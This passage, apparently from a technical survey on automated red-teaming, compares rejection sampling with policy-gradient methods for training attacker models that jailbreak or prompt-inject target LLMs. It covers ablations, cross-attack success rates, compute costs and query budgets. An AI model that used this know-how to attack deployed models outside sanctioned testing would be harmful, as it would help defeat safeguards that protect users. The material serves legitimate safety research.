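| Learned Z, reward multiplied by the starting model's probability | 14 |
| Learned Z, new fluency test | 67 |
| Batch average in place of Z, new fluency test | 106 |
| Comparison of pairs, new fluency test | 108 |
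| Comparison of pairs, similar rewards ignored, new fluency test | 121 |

The new fluency test made the largest difference. Without any fluency requirement, the attacker wrote gibberish that the judge scored highly, and it found no successful attacks. Removing the learned Z also helped, but a simple batch average did as well as comparing pairs. Ignoring similar rewards added 13 unique attacks, about the size of the variation between runs in the main experiment.

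Cross-attacks confirmed that Stable-GFlowNet's prompts were more varied than the plain GFlowNet's. After Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned the target to refuse the plain GFlowNet's prompts, 22.5% of Stable-GFlowNet's still succeeded. When they fine-tuned the target to refuse Stable-GFlowNet's prompts instead, 0.03% of the plain GFlowNet's succeeded. Stable-GFlowNet's success rate also stayed high, at 93.6%, when measured with a different safety classifier.

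The plain GFlowNet in these tests appears to be only the exploration stage, without the final fine-tuning that had raised success so much for Lee and colleagues. So the comparison doesn't show whether more stable exploration makes fine-tuning unnecessary. A developer could also combine the two by filtering all the prompts Stable-GFlowNet generates during training and fine-tuning a fresh attacker on those that pass.

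## What each method costs

Rejection sampling and policy-gradient training both use most of their compute to generate and score attacks. Each attack takes about the same amount of compute under either method, so the method that needs fewer attacks to reach a given strength usually uses less compute overall.

### A cost model

If an attacker writes N prompts and the developer makes S gradient steps, the run costs roughly

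C = N · ( c_A + k · c_T + m · c_J ) + S · c_S,

where c_A is the cost of writing one prompt, c_T of one target reply, c_J of one judge call and c_S of one gradient step. Each prompt gets k replies and m judge calls. Memory is a separate cost, because it determines how many GPUs the developer has to rent and for how long.

| Cost | Rejection sampling | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Writing prompts | All before the update | A new batch for every update |
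| Target replies | k per prompt | k per prompt |
| Judge calls | m per prompt | m per prompt |
| Gradient steps | On the kept prompts only | On successes and failures, with extra passes for the probability ratio and the KL penalty |
| Memory | Target and judge needed only while sampling | Target and judge needed throughout, plus a value model for PPO |

The values of k and m vary a good deal. Tava used one reply and one judge call per attack, while Lee and colleagues used five of each. Bullwinkel and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as both target and judge. The judge scored the attacker's prompt as well as the reply, so their attacker needed more calls to the judge than to the target.

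### The price of a success

Rejection sampling takes 1/p attacks on average for each prompt it keeps, where p is the success rate. Perez and colleagues' untrained attacker had a success rate of 3.7%, so it needed about 27 questions per success. After one round of fine-tuning, it would have needed 11 or 12.

An estimate based on the average success rate can greatly understate the number of attacks needed. If one behavior has a success rate of 7.9% and another 0.1%, collecting ten successes for each takes about 10,100 attacks, almost all of them on the harder one. Using the 4% average, the estimate for 20 successes would be only 500 attacks.

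The compute a policy-gradient run needs depends on the number of updates, behaviors and attacks per group. In Tava's first study, each run had 24 updates, 96 behaviors and groups of 16 attacks, or 36,864 attacks in total. Each job ran on one 80 GB A100 GPU. Testing the attacker during training took another 5,824 attacks per run, or 16% more. Tava's follow-up reports that the three runs together made 4,582 gradient steps, so the attacker wrote about 24 training attacks per step.

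Other attackers have needed similar numbers of queries. *PISmith* (2026), which trains a prompt-injection attacker by reinforcement learning, used 15,000 target queries, making ten passes over 100 cases with 15 attempts per case in each pass. It estimates about 30,000 queries for RL-Hammer, an earlier attacker that trains against two targets at once.

Padmakumar and colleagues report that their GRPO run used 16 H100 GPUs for about 15 hours per pass through the training data, or about 240 GPU-hours. Eight of those GPUs served only the judge.

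### Training times measured on one target

Lee and colleagues timed four kinds of training against Llama-2-7b-chat, using A100 GPUs.

| Training | Time | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 5 days 7 hours | 77.7 GB |
| PPO with novelty rewards | 4 days 7 hours | 79.9 GB |
| GFlowNet exploration | 1 day 18 hours | 77.7 GB |
| Final fine-tuning on stored prompts | 2 hours | 37.3 GB |

The last row greatly understates the resources fine-tuning required because it excludes the search that produced the 9,021 training prompts. The full pipeline took about 44 hours, of which fine-tuning took less than 5%. Fine-tuning needed half the memory because it ran without the target or the judge.

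Even with the search included, the pipeline took about a third as long as REINFORCE. One likely reason is that about half of the GFlowNet's training prompts came from its replay buffer, which already stored their scores, so they required no new replies. The comparison covers one target and one implementation, and a different number of updates could change which method is faster.

Lee and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how long rejection sampling would take, though they didn't time it. The exploration stage collected about 1.6 million target replies in 42 hours, or 38,000 an hour. The warm-started attacker succeeded against this target 0.17% of the time, so collecting 9,021 successes would take about 5.3 million prompts. With one reply per prompt, sampling would take almost six days, slightly longer than REINFORCE took.

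The same small model succeeded 8.13% of the time when its prompt included five example attacks. At that rate, 111,000 prompts would be enough, and sampling them would take about three hours. Both estimates assume that target replies took nearly all of the exploration time, and they leave out the time needed to retest the successes. The resulting prompts might also stay close to the five examples. But the starting success rate matters more here than the choice of training method, since it changes the estimate by a factor of almost 50.

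### Expensive targets

*Agent Against Agent* (2026) estimates that a reinforcement learning attacker needs about 10,000 queries to its target, which can cost more than $100 for a model such as GPT-5. The paper proposes a rival method, so its estimate may be biased upward, but its query count is lower than PISmith's.

At one cent per query, one of Tava's runs would cost about $370 for the target's replies. A success found by rejection sampling would cost 25 cents at a success rate of 4% and $10 at 0.1%.

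When queries to the target are expensive, the better method is the one that improves the attacker more per reply. Rejection sampling can reuse stored successes, but on-policy training improves the attacker as it goes, so later queries are more likely to succeed. In one setting, Hu and colleagues found that a frozen attacker needed about 17 times as many samples to match Red-TTT, which updates its attacker.

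When the target is a cheap local model, gradient steps and GPU rental make up a larger share of the total cost. GPU rental can be expensive even when the attacker isn't trained. *AgenticRed* (2026) describes an automated search for better red-teaming systems. The search used three GPUs for five days, one each for the attacker, the target and the judge. The GPUs cost an estimated $500 to $1,000, while the search's calls to GPT-5 cost about $10.

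### Memory and the value model

In Lee and colleagues' measurements, PPO with novelty rewards used only about 2 GB more memory than REINFORCE. PPO's value model added little because the attacker had 124 million parameters and the target and judge were far larger.

The value model's memory use matters more when the attacker is large. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of Tava's 14-billion-parameter attacker, 4-billion-parameter target and 13-billion-parameter judge take about 62 GB, so all three can fit on an 80 GB GPU. A separate value model as large as the attacker would add 28 GB and require a second GPU. GRPO and rejection sampling don't use a value model, so they don't need this extra memory.

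Training a low-rank adapter, as Bullwinkel and colleagues do, also avoids storing a separate starting model for the KL penalty.

A developer who also trains the target can save memory by using one model as both attacker and target. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) does this. A full run with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct took 2 hours 43 minutes, compared with 1 hour 51 minutes for training the same model only to defend against a fixed set of attacks. The extra time roughly matches the 50% increase in training samples.

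### Slow conversations and parallel sampling

Multi-turn attacks take longer because each message depends on the target's previous reply. A five-turn conversation needs five replies in sequence, however many GPUs the developer has. Zhang and colleagues chose rejection sampling over PPO for HARM because of this delay.

Rejection sampling can require as many replies as policy-gradient training. HARM samples N messages at each turn and continues with one of them, so a five-turn conversation takes 5N replies. GRPO also takes 5N replies if it runs N separate five-turn conversations. Rejection sampling saves time mainly by collecting its conversations in one go instead of waiting for a new set before every update.

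Ending conversations early saves computation under either method, and it saves more as the attacker improves. Bullwinkel and colleagues end a conversation once the judge's score exceeds 0.9. If each turn has a 30% chance of exceeding that score, a conversation with a five-turn limit lasts 2.8 turns on average instead of five, which saves 45% of the replies.

Rejection sampling also makes better use of many machines. Every prompt in a round comes from the same attacker, so the developer can generate all of them at once. Policy-gradient training can run each batch in parallel, but the next batch can't start until the slowest reply arrives and the update then finishes. GPUs reserved for the target and judge may sit idle during the update.

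This advantage shrinks if the target's provider limits the number of queries per minute. At 600 queries per minute, 36,864 attacks take about an hour with either method, and policy-gradient training adds only the time for its updates.

### Reusing stored prompts on a new target

When the target changes, a developer can test old prompts on the new target instead of searching again, as Lee and colleagues did with the prompts from their exploration stage. They had to recalculate the harm scores but not the fluency scores, which depend only on the starting attacker.

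Reusing stored prompts on a new target avoids generating prompts and updating the attacker during exploration, but still requires calls to the target and judge. Rescoring all of the roughly 320,000 stored prompts with five replies each would take 1.6 million replies, as many as the original exploration. Rescoring only the 9,000 or so earlier successes would take about 45,000 replies, or a little over an hour at the speed estimated above, but would leave out prompts that failed on the old target and might work on the new one.

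A developer can also reuse prompts from a policy-gradient run against a new target, so they are worth saving even if training discards them after each update. Reuse works best when the old and new targets share weaknesses, and the saved prompts won't include any kind of attack that the old attacker never tried.

### When training an attacker pays off

Mazeika and colleagues left both the supervised and the reinforcement learning attackers of Perez and colleagues out of HarmBench because fine-tuning a separate attacker for each behavior would have exceeded their computing budget. The decision therefore doesn't favor rejection sampling over reinforcement learning.

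The compute requirement came largely from training so many attackers. Lee and colleagues' full pipeline took 44 hours per attacker. At that rate, training one for each of HarmBench's 400 text behaviors would take more than 17,000 GPU-hours for a single target. HarmBench did include GCG, a search method that takes about 20 minutes on an A100 to write one prompt against a 7-billion-parameter model. One GCG prompt for each behavior would take about 133 GPU-hours.

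Many newer attackers take the behavior as part of their input, so one training run can cover every behavior. Whether training is worthwhile then depends on the number of behaviors. *PISmith* used 15,000 target queries for training and then ten per test case. TAP, which needs no training, used an average of 48.3 per case. Training therefore saves 38.3 queries per case, which offsets the initial 15,000 after about 390 cases. On the 1,700 cases in the test, PISmith used 32,000 queries in total and TAP about 82,000. For only 200 cases, TAP would have used fewer queries, 9,660 compared with 17,000.

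### One budget at two success rates

The following example gives rejection sampling and GRPO the same number of attacks as one of Tava's runs. The prices are illustrative, and the other assumptions are simplified.

- The attacker writes 36,864 prompts, and each gets one target reply and one judge call.
- Writing a prompt costs 0.1 cents, a target reply 1 cent, a judge call 0.1 cents and a gradient step on eight prompts 0.5 cents. GPU rental is included in these prices.
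- Every prompt from the starting attacker has the same chance of success, and the judge makes no mistakes.
- Rejection sampling draws all its prompts in one round and makes three passes over the successes.
- GRPO follows Tava's schedule of 24 batches, each with 96 groups of 16 and at most 64 gradient steps. It skips a batch with fewer than four informative groups and stops after six skips in a row.

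| Method and starting success rate | Data from the starting attacker | Gradient steps | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling, 4% | 1,475 successes | 553 | $445 |
| GRPO, 4% | 46 informative groups in the first batch | Up to 1,536 | Up to $450 |
| Rejection sampling, 0.1% | 37 successes | 14 | $442 |
| GRPO, 0.1% | 1.5 informative groups in the first batch | Probably none at first | $111 if it stops after six batches |

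At a 4% success rate, the two methods cost almost the same, because gradient steps account for less than 2% of either total. The better choice then depends on which method produces the stronger attacker after 36,864 attacks. Tava's GRPO attackers started near 4% and ended with first-attempt success rates of 58% to 81%. There is no comparable result for rejection sampling, which might do better if the same budget were split over several rounds.

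At a 0.1% success rate, neither method has much to learn from. GRPO has about a 7% chance of getting four informative groups in a batch, so the run has roughly a 65% chance of stopping after six batches without an update. Rejection sampling always finishes, but 37 successes are few for training an attacker to handle 96 behaviors. Collecting 1,475 successes would take about 1.5 million attacks and cost $17,700.

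A developer could instead keep sampling until GRPO has 46 informative groups. At a 0.1% success rate, the first update would take about 46,000 attacks and cost $556. Later updates would be cheaper if the attacker improved. If each update doubled the success rate, the attacker would reach 3.2% after five updates and about 91,000 attacks. Tava's attackers took roughly six updates to double their success rate, against a target that was also learning. At that pace, reaching 3.2% would take about 545,000 attacks.

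Most of this saving comes from updating early, which rejection sampling can do too. The developer could fine-tune on the first 46 successes and then sample again, though this risks making the attacker repetitive.

A realistic judge would make the 0.1% case worse. At the error rates used earlier, it would accept about 770 prompts, of which only 33 would be real successes. Retesting all 770 once would cost about $8, but the developer would still have very little training data.

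At these prices, each success costs $12 at a success rate of 0.1% and 30 cents at 4%. A warm start or an easier first target that raises the rate from 0.1% to 4% would cut the cost per success by a factor of 40, far more than the difference in cost between the two methods' gradient steps.
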